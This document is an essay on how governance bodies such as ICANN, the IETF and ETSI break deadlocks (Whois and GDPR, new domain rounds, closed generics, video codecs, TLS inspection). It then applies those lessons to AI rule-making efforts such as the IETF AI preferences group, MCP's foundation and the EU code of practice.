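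The temporary rule's expiry date did more to end the deadlock than the lawsuit did. The policy process began after a request from the Council's chair in July 2018 (Forrest, 2018, *Expedited Policy Development Process Initiation Request*), and the Board acted on the 29 resulting recommendations in May 2019, days before the rule was due to expire. The groups had failed to agree for far longer when they had no deadline. If the rule had lapsed, each registrar would have applied its own reading of the GDPR. Trademark owners would have lost any common standard, and registrars would have lost their legal cover, so hardly anyone gained by holding out.

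However, the agreement covered only what registrars should collect and publish. It left the harder question of who could see the hidden records to a second phase. Turning the agreement into contract language took years, and in the meantime ICANN told registries and registrars to keep following the substance of the temporary rule. The permanent Registration Data Policy came out in February 2024 and became binding in August 2025, so a rule with a one-year limit governed the industry, in effect, for more than seven years.

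### Who may see the hidden records

The second phase had no expiry date and is still unfinished. Its working group designed the System for Standardized Access/Disclosure (SSAD), through which police, trademark lawyers and others would request data that registrars no longer publish. Trademark, business and government participants complained that the design left most decisions to individual registrars.

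The GNSO Council sent 18 recommendations to the Board in October 2020. In March 2021 the Board ordered a staff assessment, which arrived in January 2022 (GNSO Council (2026)). According to the *ICANN86 Policy Recap* from OpenSRS, a Tucows brand, the expected use of the system did not justify the cost of building it. The Council then asked the Board to pause while ICANN ran a simpler two-year pilot, the Registration Data Request Service. The Board agreed in February 2023, on the understanding that the two bodies would resume talks no later than two years after the service opened (GNSO Council (2026)).

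The pilot ended in November 2025, and its supervising committee concluded that the 18 recommendations depended on one another and that the Council should ask the Board to reject them all. The purpose was to reopen a policy that the pilot had overtaken, since the bylaws let the Council write a Supplemental Recommendation after a refusal. The Council's chair passed on the committee's advice (Payne (2026), in *GNSO Council Dialogue with ICANN Board re*), and the Board refused the package on 12 March 2026, nearly five and a half years after receiving it.

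The refusal came with conditions. Sinha (2026), in *GNSO Expedited Policy Development Process (EPDP) Phase 2 Final Report*, told the Council that the Board expected four things in the new version:

- All registrars must take part.
- The policy must explain how requests work when a registrar's own privacy service hides the customer.
- Registrars must answer authenticated urgent requests by an agreed deadline.
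- The system must be able to confirm that a requester really is a police force and, later, confirm the identity of other kinds of user.

The Board cannot write the policy itself, but a list like this comes close to doing so. It lowers the risk of a second refusal, but it also weakens the Council's claim to be where the groups reach their agreement.

The new drafting team is open to any Council member and can invite thirteen others. Registries and registrars have four of those places, and commercial and noncommercial users have three each. ALAC, which represents individual users, the GAC, which represents governments, and ICANN's security committee have one each. This involves governments and individual users earlier than a Council vote would. The team's proposals are due by February 2027 and still need the consent of both Houses, so registries and registrars can block them. The Council has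 warned the team not to "relitigate carefully drafted compromises".

Registrars have gained most from this stall. They could choose whether to join the pilot, and each decides for itself whether to release a record. But they have some interest in a settlement, because, as OpenSRS points out, they now have to check every requester's identity themselves, and an accreditation scheme would take over that work. By September 2025, INTA, the International Trademark Association, opposed keeping the request service going and complained of more than a decade of policy failures. When the pilot ended that November, ICANN extended the service anyway, until November 2027.

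Before 2018, records stayed open as long as no decision was made, so trademark owners were content with the delay. They became its main critics once the lack of a decision kept records closed. Privacy advocates moved the other way. Neither side had changed its goal, but the delay now favored privacy advocates.

### Fourteen years between rounds

ICANN took applications for new domain endings from January to May 2012 and received 1,930. Its guidebook set a goal of opening another round within a year, but the next window did not open until 30 April 2026.

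No group vetoed a second round. The work went through stages that each had to wait for the one before:

1. ICANN reviewed the first round, and a GNSO working group that began in 2016 rewrote the rules. It reported early in 2021.
2. ICANN's staff spent until the end of 2022 working out how to carry out the recommendations. The main plan would have taken five years, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN bans closed generics for the foreseeable*, and the Board preferred a quicker and cheaper variant.
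3. The Board adopted the recommendations in batches from March 2023, refused some, and waited for the Council's revised versions.
4. A separate group wrote policy on endings in non-Latin scripts. It had planned to finish in November 2025, then cut 13 months from its schedule.
5. ICANN published the new guidebook in December 2025, and the Board approved the standard contract in March 2026.

The fourth stage suggests that some of the time was slack, because the group cut more than a year from its timetable when others complained. But most of the gap came from doing the steps one after another in a process that depended on volunteers and had no deadline like the one the GDPR imposed.

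While ICANN took no applications, the registries that ran .com and the endings from the 2012 round benefited because they faced no competition from a further round. Trademark owners also saved money, since they often pay to register their brands defensively in each new ending. Those who lost out are harder to identify because many never applied. They include anyone who would have started a business around a new ending in, say, 2016.

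The round that finally opened drew fewer applications than the last. National Law Review's *ICANN Announces Reveal Day and Key Deadlines for 2026 New gTLD Round* (2026) reports 1,616 paid applications. TechRadar's *Could .chatgpt and .claude be the next generation of web domains?* (2026) reports that 85 percent came from North America and Europe. It also reports that only 21 sought endings in non-Latin scripts, so the long wait did not produce the range of languages that ICANN (2026) had advertised by inviting applications in 27 scripts.

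The wait may not be over. At ICANN's Bali meeting in October 2026, governments asked for new rules against abusive domains to take effect before the first new endings go live. Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* notes that their communiqué contained no formal consensus advice, so the Board can decline without the special vote. If the Board agrees to the request, the launch will depend on another unfinished policy.

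### Generic words as private domains

One dispute in the new round, over "closed generics", was a true deadlock. A closed generic is a domain ending made of an ordinary word that one company keeps for itself. Domain Incite's example is Nike running .sneakers and keeping out Adidas and Reebok. ICANN's *Closed Generics*, draft text for the applicants' guidebook, takes its definition from the standard contract. An ending is closed if only one person or organisation and its affiliates can register names in it, and generic if the word describes a class of goods, services, groups or things rather than distinguishing a brand.

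The 2012 rules did not forbid companies from reserving a generic domain ending for their own use, and ICANN received more than 180 applications to do so, including L'Oréal's for .makeup. In April 2013 the GAC advised that exclusive access to a generic word "should serve a public interest goal". ICANN had no test for that, so it told applicants to open their endings to others, withdraw for a refund, or wait for the next round, and none chose to wait.

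The working group on the next round then failed to agree on whether to allow closed generics, or even on what the existing rule was. Supporters pointed to the original policy, which allowed closed generics, and opponents pointed to what ICANN had done since 2013. A dispute over the default is worse than most deadlocks, in which the groups know what happens if they fail to agree.

The Board proposed talks between the GNSO and the GAC in March 2022, and ALAC joined later. To encourage a compromise, ICANN ruled out both a complete ban and unrestricted permission in advance. The GAC accepted this in April 2022, and so did the Council, over an objection from its noncommercial group, which saw the talks as a way for governments to gain power over policy. Fourteen people met in private with a facilitator from ICANN's staff. Outside the room, they could repeat what others had said but not who had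 said it.

The negotiators struggled to define "generic" and "public interest". In March 2023 the GAC announced that if the talks failed, no option should be off the table, "including the prohibition of Closed Generics". This reversed its earlier promise. Domain Incite suspected a negotiating tactic but couldn't tell, because the talks were secret. Opponents of closed generics now had less reason to compromise, because failed talks could lead to a ban, which they might prefer to any deal.

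The group published a draft in June with a scoring system for judging applications, and the public response was unenthusiastic. On 7 August the chairs of the GAC, the Council and ALAC ended the exercise in a joint letter (ICANN, 2023). They saw little demand for closed generics, volunteers were short of time, and a full policy would take at least 84 more weeks, not counting public comment. They asked the Board to keep such applications out until the community had a consensus policy, and wrote that the talks showed that the multistakeholder model "works".

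In ICANN's *Participant Evaluation of the Closed Generics Facilitated Dialogue Process* (2023), several participants said they had found a middle ground that people outside the room would not accept. One argued that this was inevitable, since anyone willing to compromise would have done so in the earlier working group. Another blamed the selection of members, saying that people who volunteer for a small private group tend to want a deal, so the strongest opponents turned up only at the end. Both explanations fit the record, but the second is easier to act on, because organisers can recruit the strongest opponents at the start.

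The GAC then formally advised against closed generics in the next round, and ALAC endorsed that advice in November. On 21 January 2024 the Board barred closed generics until there is "an approved methodology and criteria" for judging the public interest. Sinha (2024) did not say who would have to approve these, whereas the chairs had asked for a policy from the community. A future Board could read that wording as permission to settle the matter itself.

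The stall helped companies that would have been shut out of endings like .makeup, and governments that had disliked exclusive control from the start. It may matter more now than the chairs expected. TechRadar reports that Google and Meta both applied for .agent, and that seven applicants want .agi. If ICANN treats those words as generic, no winner can reserve the whole ending for itself.

### Two video codecs

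The IETF's best-known deadlock concerned WebRTC, a set of standards for video calls in a web browser without extra software. Two browsers can exchange video only if they support the same codec, a method of compressing and decompressing video. The working group therefore wanted to choose one that every browser must include.

The main candidates were H.264 and VP8. Many phones and conferencing systems already had H.264 built into their chips, but its patent holders charged licence fees. Google had bought the maker of VP8 in 2010 and released the codec for free. Cisco, Microsoft, Apple and Ericsson favoured H.264, while Google and Mozilla favoured VP8. A fee per copy was close to unworkable for Mozilla, which gives its browser away and lets anyone copy the code. Supporters of H.264 answered that VP8 carried patent risks too. In 2013 Nokia claimed patents on VP8 and would not promise to license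 them.

The group had settled on its audio codecs in 2012 but could not agree on video. Days before a session in Vancouver in November 2013, Cisco tried to break the stalemate by offering a free H.264 module and paying the licence fees itself, and Mozilla agreed to use it. The hums at the session were still split, and the chairs could not find consensus. Cisco's offer had removed much of the cost argument for one browser, so cost was clearly not the only thing at stake. The chairs suggested a vote, which many participants rejected on principle, and then polled the mailing list on many options without finding agreement.

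Adam Roach of Mozilla proposed the settlement in Honolulu in November 2014. Browsers and other products that claimed full compliance would have to support both codecs, but the group promised to reconsider the requirement for the non-browser products if one codec proved royalty-free. Devices that were only "compatible" were free to use any codec. The IETF published these rules as RFC 7742 in 2016.

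Requiring both codecs, VP8 and H.264, is the obvious answer, and it had been an option the year before. It failed then because everyone would have had to take on extra code and patent risk to support the other side's preferred codec. It became acceptable once Cisco's offer had cut the cost of H.264 and another year had passed without a standard. Google had gained from the delay, since Chrome and Firefox had already shipped video calls that used VP8. H.264's supporters could see that further delay would probably entrench VP8. Even so, the requirement was not binding. Apple added WebRTC to its Safari browser in 2017 with only H.264, and did not add VP8 until 2019.

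An earlier dispute over web video ended differently. When HTML, the language of web pages, gained built-in video playback, its editor, Ian Hickson, hoped to require one codec. Browser makers would not agree on any, so in 2009 he dropped the requirement and left the choice to the market. H.264 became the format that nearly every browser could play, and Mozilla eventually stopped resisting it. Letting the market choose ended the argument quickly, but it let the companies that already had the most devices in use determine the result. The ML-KEM dispute, where the IETF agreed to describe a method without recommending it, may have a similar result.

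### Inspecting encrypted traffic

Under older versions of TLS, many servers used one long-term private key to set up every connection. Anyone with a copy of that key could decrypt recorded traffic. Banks and other large organisations relied on this inside their own data centres, where they gave copies to monitoring equipment that looked for fraud, faults and intruders.

In TLS 1.3, each connection uses fresh keys that the two sides then discard, so a thief who later steals a server's key can't read old conversations. The designers removed an older method that lacked this property, called forward secrecy. In September 2016 an American banking industry group asked the TLS working group to keep the old method as an option. The working group had dropped it deliberately and refused.

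In July 2017, the cryptographer Matthew Green and several co-authors suggested that a data centre's servers could reuse one key, which the operator would share with its monitoring tools. Critics objected that a visitor could not easily tell whether a server was doing this. Russ Housley and Ralph Droms responded with a second draft, which required the browser or other client to agree before anyone could inspect its traffic. Opponents replied that a government or employer could make clients agree, and that the protocol could not restrict the feature to data centres.

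At the IETF's London meeting in March 2018, the hum again showed no consensus to take on the work, so the IETF dropped the idea and published TLS 1.3 without it that August. Supporters took it to ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, which within months published its own variant, called Enterprise TLS, in which servers reuse a key. IETF leaders objected to the use of the TLS name, and ETSI changed it to Enterprise Transport Security in 2019. That same year, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities listed the protocol's lack of forward secrecy as a flaw.

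Data centre operators therefore got a published standard, but not the IETF's endorsement or automatic inclusion in everybody's software. They could also stay on TLS 1.2. Delay had favoured their opponents, because the main standard was moving toward publication without the change the operators wanted.

### The exits, and who gained from waiting

| Exit | Where the groups used it | Who gained while nothing changed |
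|---|---|---|
| Outside law | The GDPR ended open Whois records in 2018 | Trademark owners, police and researchers who used the records |
| Temporary rule with an expiry date | The replacement for Whois, 2018–2019 | Almost nobody, which is why it worked |
| Adopting both options | Video codecs in WebRTC, 2014 | Google, whose codec was already in use |
| Letting the market choose | Video in HTML, 2009 | Companies whose devices already played H.264 |
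| Moving to another venue | TLS inspection, taken to ETSI in 2018 | Opponents of inspection |
| Leaving things as they are | Closed generics, 2024 | Opponents of private generic words |
| None yet | Access to hidden registration data | Registrars |

Each way of ending a deadlock works only in some cases. Adopting both options requires a product that can support both, and a registrar cannot both publish and hide an address. Moving the decision elsewhere requires another body with some standing, and there is none for the domain name root. Outside law is the strongest way to end a deadlock, but the groups can't call on it when they need it, and it settles the question that legislators had in mind. European lawmakers were protecting personal data, and left ICANN's groups to work out how the police should obtain it.

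An expiry date is the only way out of a deadlock that the groups can write into their own rules beforehand. It works only if letting the temporary rule lapse would hurt all sides, because a group that would be happy to see the rule expire can just wait. The pause in ICANN's own reviews also has an end date, but critics of the pause doubt that the date puts any pressure on the Board.

### Protection or failure

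A stall can mean that a minority used its protection as the designers intended, or that the procedure was inadequate. The blockers will usually say they used the protection properly, while the people they blocked will blame the procedure. Neither the length of the stall nor the size of the blocking group is enough to show which explanation is right.

A fairer test is to ask whether the rule that stays in force during the stall would pass if somebody proposed it today to the same groups under the same procedure. If it would pass, the blockers are defending something the groups consent to. If it would fail, the blockers are using a protection against unwanted change to keep a rule that survives only because it was there first.

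TLS inspection passes this test as a case of protection, because its opponents were defending TLS 1.3 without an inspection option, and the IETF approved that version in 2018. Open Whois records fail it. If someone had proposed in 2010 that every registrar publish its customers' home addresses, the noncommercial group would have opposed it, and so would the registrars, who would have had to pay for it and handle the complaints. Together they had enough votes to deny it a supermajority. The wait between domain rounds also fails, since the Council's own policy had called for further rounds.

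During the codec dispute, hardly anybody in the working group wanted the rule in force, which did not require browsers to share any codec. Each camp had respectable reasons for the replacement it preferred, but the stall was still a failure of procedure because it left the unwanted rule in place.

Closed generics are a harder case because neither a ban nor permission was likely to pass in the GNSO. When no available rule has consent, the test has to be whom the default harms and whether they can avoid it. A cosmetics company that cannot reserve .makeup for itself can still apply for its brand name, or run .makeup and sell names to its rivals. The ban does the company some harm, but much less than publishing a home address could do to someone hiding from a violent partner. The Board's decision to leave the default in place was therefore defensible, though the talks failed at the task it had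 given them.

The dispute over hidden registration data has not yet produced a clear answer. The present arrangement would struggle to pass, since trademark owners oppose it and the Board wants registrars' participation to be compulsory. But if a system released records too easily, the people exposed could not take the information back, whereas a wrongly refused request can be made again.

The test has two weaknesses. Nobody can hold these imaginary votes, so partisans can predict whichever result suits them, and the forecast is only as good as the evidence about what each group wanted at the time. The test also undervalues old rules, because people build businesses and habits around them, and that reliance is a reason to keep a rule that no new proposal could claim. Reliance justifies changing a rule slowly, with notice and time to adapt, but it is a poor excuse for the ten years of open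 Whois records that followed the Council's votes of 2007.

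## Group consent tried on rules for AI

Five attempts to make rules for AI have already brought companies and other groups into one process. The IETF has a working group on signals that websites could use to tell AI companies how they may use the sites' content. The Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation, oversees the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. The European Commission organised the drafting of a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with more than 120 partner organisations, wrote a framework on synthetic media (realistic images, video and sound that AI has generated or altered). The United Nations scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in July 2026.

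None of these processes requires a majority within each of several groups, so they test group consent only indirectly. They differ in who gets a seat and who writes the text.

| Attempt | Who has a seat | Who holds the pen | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF group on AI preferences | Anyone, as an individual | Two editors | No agreed standard by early November 2026 |
| Agentic AI Foundation and MCP | Eight companies, plus one member for the next tier | Two lead maintainers for MCP | A protocol in wide use |
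| EU code of practice | Nearly 1,000 participants, without votes | Independent chairs | A code that companies choose to sign |
| Partnership on AI's framework | Companies, media and civil society | The Partnership, with its partners | Voluntary guidance |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, with other groups taking part | Two co-chairs | A summary |

### What a website may refuse

Websites already use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. Because the file covers only access, a site that wants to appear in search results but stay out of AI training has to find out which crawler each company uses for which purpose and write a rule for each crawler.

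In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group to replace this with one shared signal, and gave it until August. The charter on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page requires the group to define a vocabulary of preferences, a way to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling preferences that conflict. It leaves out technical enforcement and auditing of AI training, so a company could read a site's preference and ignore it without breaking the standard.

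Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, are drafting the vocabulary, which grew out of a proposal by Open Future. According to Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus at a design meeting in July 2025, so they issued a last call in September.

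The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) recounts that several participants then objected to the whole approach. Their most important objection was that AI is a technique and not a purpose. Search engines use it at many stages, as do translation and accessibility tools, so a site that refused "AI" might refuse services it wanted. On this view, a site should state what people may do with a page and leave the choice of tools to programmers.

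In slides for the November meeting of the IETF's AI Preferences group, the chairs acknowledged that the last call had failed. Many people had joined since the spring, and the chairs had not realised how strong the disagreements were. They moved the deadline to August 2026 and called their chances of meeting it "currently unforeseeable". Newcomers had also joined the dispute over encryption in the TLS group, where the chairs worried that campaigners had recruited them. The newcomers to AI Preferences helped the group, because a standard that ignored search engines and their users would probably have failed after publication.

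### Search, training and answers

Publishers generally want search engines to list their pages, but many don't want an AI system to answer readers' questions from those pages. Some companies that build AI also run search engines and use the same material for both. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) describes how the group tried to reconcile these interests in October 2025. Participants from these companies argued that the vocabulary's categories should depend on what a user sees, such as a link with an extract or a summary, rather than on how the system produced it.

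A small team drafted categories along those lines. Then a search company's representatives confirmed that ordinary search depends on training models on the pages in its index, so the company could not have honored a site's request to allow search but refuse all training. The team changed the permission for search to include whatever training a search engine needs. The group could not agree to call the category "search" because people meant different things by the word, so it used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder.

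The definitions have kept moving, as successive drafts and minutes show.

| Date | What a refusal of "training" covers | Use of pages in AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | AI training, with generative AI as a sub-category | No separate category |
| October 2025 | Training or fine-tuning a foundation model | "AI output" |
| April 2026 | Producing or refining any AI model | "AI input", still undefined |
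| September 2026 | Changing the learned parameters of a generative model | "AI use" |

The April 2026 change came from a meeting in Toronto. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), participants worried that a company could train a model to classify pages and later use it to generate text. In a poll, they strongly preferred the broader definition. Another poll split 75 to 25 percent in favor of dropping a rule that limited search results to verbatim extracts, which might have prevented translation. The chairs treated both results as preliminary until the mailing list confirmed them.

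By September, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) had returned to the narrower scope, limiting "AI training" to generative models. It defines a generative model by how people use it, not by its designer's purpose, which partly answers the worry about a model that is later used for something else. The draft does not explain the reversal. Under the IETF's procedure, editors can't simply follow a poll, and thirty people in a room are a weak basis for a standard that every website might use. But a publisher who left Toronto thinking that the group had settled the matter would have reason to wonder who had changed it.

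EDRLab, a French nonprofit that works on digital publishing, had described the broader definition as an apparent consensus. It reported that about 30 people attended in person, with others online, and that most participants were Americans with web technology backgrounds. Discussion ran at the same time through email, a software-development site and meeting chat, where anyone could build support for an alternative at any moment. EDRLab thought the participants were acting in good faith but wondered why they spent so much time on search and neglected AI answers, which mattered more to EDRLab. In March the chair, Mark Nottingham, had told the IETF (2026) that the group made progress at its special meetings but little in between. This favours organisations that can send someone to meetings in Zürich and Toronto.

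Separately, libraries and researchers wanted the standard to list good reasons for overriding a preference, such as accessibility and academic research, so that cautious institutions would not stop lawful work. Opponents replied that an engineering group should not grant exceptions. In the September draft, Keller and Thomson take neither side. They state that a recipient chooses whether to follow a preference and that existing copyright exceptions still apply.

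That draft opens with a warning in capital letters that its contents do not reflect consensus, in whole or in part. The group therefore missed its second deadline. Its other document, on attaching preferences to web pages, had expired by July. Participants are still debating whether a person who gives an assistant a link has "directly provided" the page, which would put it outside the category of AI use. According to the IETF mailing list, Nottingham polled members on 6 November about another special meeting in February 2027.

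### Four companies go ahead

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a simpler signal. Kevin Kelley, who leads Anthropic's work on technical standards, had submitted it to the working group in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A site adds one new entry to robots.txt listing the pages that AI companies should not train on. The entry relies on the group's September definition of training. A site without the entry has expressed no preference, even if it already blocks every crawler with a general rule.

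Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* notes that the draft describing the opt-out signal is an individual's and not an official IETF document. It also reports that, according to Kelley, the group had set aside its own attachment draft to concentrate on the vocabulary. Kelley wrote that Anthropic had begun building support for the signal. According to Engadget's *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*, Microsoft plans to start honoring it on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year, while OpenAI promised support within months. The signal can't remove pages that companies have already collected.

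The IETF's motto calls for rough consensus and running code, but the companies are moving to running code before the group has reached rough consensus. Publishers may soon be able to refuse training by four large companies with one entry, which two years of meetings had not achieved. However, the companies chose the part of the dispute that was easiest for them to concede. The shared signal does not affect search or cover the use of pages in AI answers. Unless a site specifies otherwise, Google will also treat the signal as refusing Gemini's use of its pages as sources, but it keeps a separate control for the AI summaries in its search results. Microsoft will offer a separate preference for answers.

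Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, argues in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the announcements and much of the press coverage left out the standards process and the wider policy disputes over AI, search and competition. She has a good point, because a reader could easily mistake the opt-out plan for an agreed IETF standard. The group can still change its definition of training. If it does, the companies will have to choose between its definition and their own, and website owners will have no say in that choice.

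### Eight companies and two maintainers

Unlike the working group, MCP's developers have never had trouble finishing a text. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and transferred it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others founded. Eight companies have guaranteed board seats: Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The next tier of paying members shares a single seat. Only those eight have representatives on the committee that sets the foundation's technical direction.

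The foundation doesn't write MCP. Bucknall and colleagues report that two lead maintainers hold "ultimate authority" over the protocol for life, and that six core maintainers under them make technical decisions. Anyone may contribute, but only the two lead maintainers may propose changes to how MCP is governed. One of them also chairs the foundation's technical committee.

IETF participants can remove their leaders. Twenty people who meet the attendance rules can petition for a recall committee, which is drawn at random like the committee that appoints leaders and can dismiss an officeholder by a three-quarters vote. Neither MCP nor the foundation gives its community a similar power. Bucknall and colleagues also compare the foundation with its sister projects. At PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for building AI, a supermajority of core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer, and active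 contributors to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, elect its steering committee. No sister fund in the comparison limits how many top-tier members it can have.

For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to its charter, new policies or an increase in the cap. Of the five attempts, this comes closest to a group veto, and the companies that hold it develop the technology.

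Bucknall and colleagues worry that maintainers could favour their employers' products or block features that would help a competitor, though they do not claim that anyone has abused these powers. Supporters of the arrangement can answer that a protocol needs a coherent design while it grows quickly, and that two people can fix a security flaw faster than a working group can. They can add that unhappy contributors may copy the code and start again, but this argument is weak because most of the companies that could back a rival protocol already support MCP.

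A security dispute shows how much depends on who makes the final decision. In April 2026 the firm OX Security disclosed that one method of starting MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to an agent, passed commands to the operating system without checking them. Anyone who could alter a settings file could use this to run a harmful program. Anthropic replied that MCP's design relies on such files being trustworthy and that application developers must protect them. One proposed fix would also have broken the way every existing server of that type starts. Anthropic may have been right, but at the IETF a chair would have had to decide whether its reply answered the objection, and the people who raised it could have appealed.

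### A code that companies sign

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on makers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to chair four working groups. The chairs circulated three drafts for comment and published the final code in July 2025, about ten weeks late. Participants included model makers, academics, rights holders and campaign groups. Model makers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which campaigners criticised as privileged access.

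Companies consent individually, by signing the code. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

Letting each company decide whether to sign avoids a problem with ICANN's procedure, in which four registries and registrars can stop a rule for everybody. Meta's refusal to sign did not block the code for other companies. The model makers could still influence the text, because a code that nobody signed would have embarrassed the Commission. The other groups had less bargaining power because they had no signature to withhold. Many rights holders disliked the copyright chapter, but the code took effect anyway.

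The same chapter gives the IETF's work some of the force that its charter excludes. Signatories promise to obey robots.txt when they collect web pages and to respect other widely accepted machine-readable signals. European copyright law also lets owners reserve their rights against automated copying. EDRLab argues that a preference in robots.txt would be enough to reserve those rights, though a court might disagree. The engineers agreed to avoid legal questions, but the effect of their wording on companies will depend partly on European law.

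### Advice and a summary

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Companies contribute money, public-interest members pay no dues, and both have seats on the board. Its synthetic media framework gives guidance on consent, disclosure and harmful uses for people who build tools and people who create or distribute content.

*Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) studies the framework together with an earlier project, in which the Partnership helped oversee Facebook's competition for software that detects deepfakes. Leibowicz counts 18 institutions that formally took part in one or both, though she names 19: ten companies, six civil society and research organisations, and three news organisations. She interviewed 13 people from these institutions, seven of them from industry, and ten government policymakers who had not been involved.

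Interviewees stressed how much depends on trust among the participants. The interviews also suggest that labels on AI-generated content help audiences judge what they see less than the labels' supporters hope. Leibowicz worked on both projects, and several people declined to be interviewed because of their employers, so the study gives better evidence of how participants understood the work than of whether companies changed their products. The framework is voluntary, and companies can skip any part they dislike.

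The UN Global Dialogue is even further from making decisions. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts, and gave the Dialogue a mandate to share experience on non-military AI. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, run the meetings and summarise them. Companies, civil society and researchers can take part, but only governments negotiate which subjects should have priority. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027.

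The Dialogue shares the Internet Governance Forum's weakness, since nobody must act on its summary. It also gives governments a more distinct role from the start. Its one advantage over the forum is a body of experts assigned to inform it. That could keep delegates from arguing about basic facts, although scientific agreement did not settle the internet's disputes over money and authority.

### The conditions ICANN relies on

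ICANN's voting rules work in a setting that few AI bodies share. Five features of it matter most.

| Condition | Domain names | Rules for how AI systems behave |
|---|---|---|
| A single root that firms cannot do without | Yes | No |
| Enforcement by contract | Yes | Only where a buyer, a supplier or a law creates it |
| A narrow mission | Yes, in ICANN's bylaws | Not by nature, though a body could take one rule at a time |
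| A technical test of success | Partly | Sometimes |
| Slow change | Mostly | No |

ICANN manages the root of the domain name system, so a registry that left ICANN would disappear from nearly everyone's internet. An AI developer could leave a rule-making body and keep its models, customers and computers. The IETF manages without such a hold because network effects mean that a company that departs from a standard mostly harms itself. Rules on AI behaviour usually create the opposite incentive, since a developer gains little when a competitor's assistant refuses a dangerous request and may win customers by answering it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the closest AI equivalent to the root, because an agent that can't use it loses access to many tools, but it determines how tools connect and not what an agent should do with them.

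ICANN's contracts let it take a registry's business away, but no existing contract covers all AI developers. Companies that rent out computing power could put a shared rule into their terms, and so could governments when they buy AI systems. They would then decide which rules to include, and some of them develop AI themselves. A developer could also bind itself through its own charter, but this would give groups real power over only that company.

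ICANN's bylaws exclude website content from its mission, which spares its groups most arguments about speech, politics and morals. Rules for an AI assistant's behaviour would raise all three. Narrowing a body's mission to one question at a time would help only if people on both sides could accept the same answer. The working group on AI preferences had one narrow question and still has no agreement after almost two years.

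Anyone can check whether a domain name leads to the right address. A laboratory can measure how often a model refuses a certain request, but not how often it should. The preferences group had the same difficulty with search. Its members understood how search engines work but disagreed about which uses of a publisher's page were fair.

ICANN took fourteen years to open a second round of domain endings, and the root kept working in the meantime. AI is spreading faster. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 70,000 MCP servers about 15 months after release, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach that many hosts. A rule that takes six years to pass could easily arrive after the product it was meant for is gone.

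### For and against the comparison

The main objection to the comparison with ICANN, made by Milton Mueller, is that AI has no equivalent of the domain name system's root. ICANN's groups have also often spent years on matters as limited as the handling of a registrant's home address, and a body for AI would face harder questions with less authority.

Leibowicz borrows her definition of a multistakeholder process from ICANN, including the idea that "agreements are based on cooperation". The definition fits the Partnership on AI well enough, but it leaves out the seats, thresholds and contracts that make an agreement at ICANN binding. A company that claims to follow ICANN's example may have copied its meetings but not these arrangements.

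People who find the comparison useful can make a more modest case. Bucknall and colleagues treat the IETF as evidence that open participation, fixed terms and removable leaders can coexist with technical work, not as a model to copy exactly. That evidence counters the claim that two permanent maintainers are the only practical choice. ICANN's rules on absent voters, replacement members, deadlines and self-interested votes are useful in the same way, because they address problems that would arise in group votes on any subject.

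They can also argue that using the common root is partly a choice, which operators of lookup servers make because their users expect it. Large customers could in principle create a similar expectation for AI by refusing to buy systems that ignore a common rule, but it would be much harder to sustain. An operator who leaves the common root loses contact with most of the internet the same day, while a customer who buys a system outside the common rule may notice only a lower price.

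The comparison is most useful to a government setting conditions for its own purchases, or to a company willing to give outsiders votes on its AI assistant's defaults. Each can already impose its rules without a central point of control like the DNS root.

### One proposal under four procedures

In this invented example, a body with 20 voting members is considering a rule that AI assistants must, by default, ask for confirmation before they spend money or send a message in the user's name. Users could switch the default off. Seven members come from developers that would have to follow the rule. Business customers have four seats, and civil society, governments and individual users have three each.

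Three of the seven developers and 12 of the other 13 members vote for the default, giving it 15 of 20 votes, or 75 percent.

| Procedure | What decides the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-house vote, as in the GNSO Council | A majority in each House, so 4 of 7 and 7 of 13 | Fails by one developer's vote |
| Five groups, as in the Empowered Community | Three groups in support and at most one against | Passes, 4 to 1 |
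| Rough consensus, as in the IETF | Whether the group has answered the developers' objection | Depends on the objection |
| Forum, as in the IGF | Nothing | The report records both views |

If one more developer voted in favour, the proposal would go from failing the two-house vote to passing with a supermajority, the strongest approval in the GNSO's procedure. It would have 4 of 7 votes in one House and 12 of 13 in the other, and a supermajority needs only a majority in one House if at least three quarters of the other agrees.

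Under the five-group rule, each group settles its position by majority. The lone opponent among the 13 is outvoted in a group of three or four, so four groups support the default and only the developers object. The developers can't block it alone, but if one more group objected, such as the governments, the default would fail with three groups still in favour.

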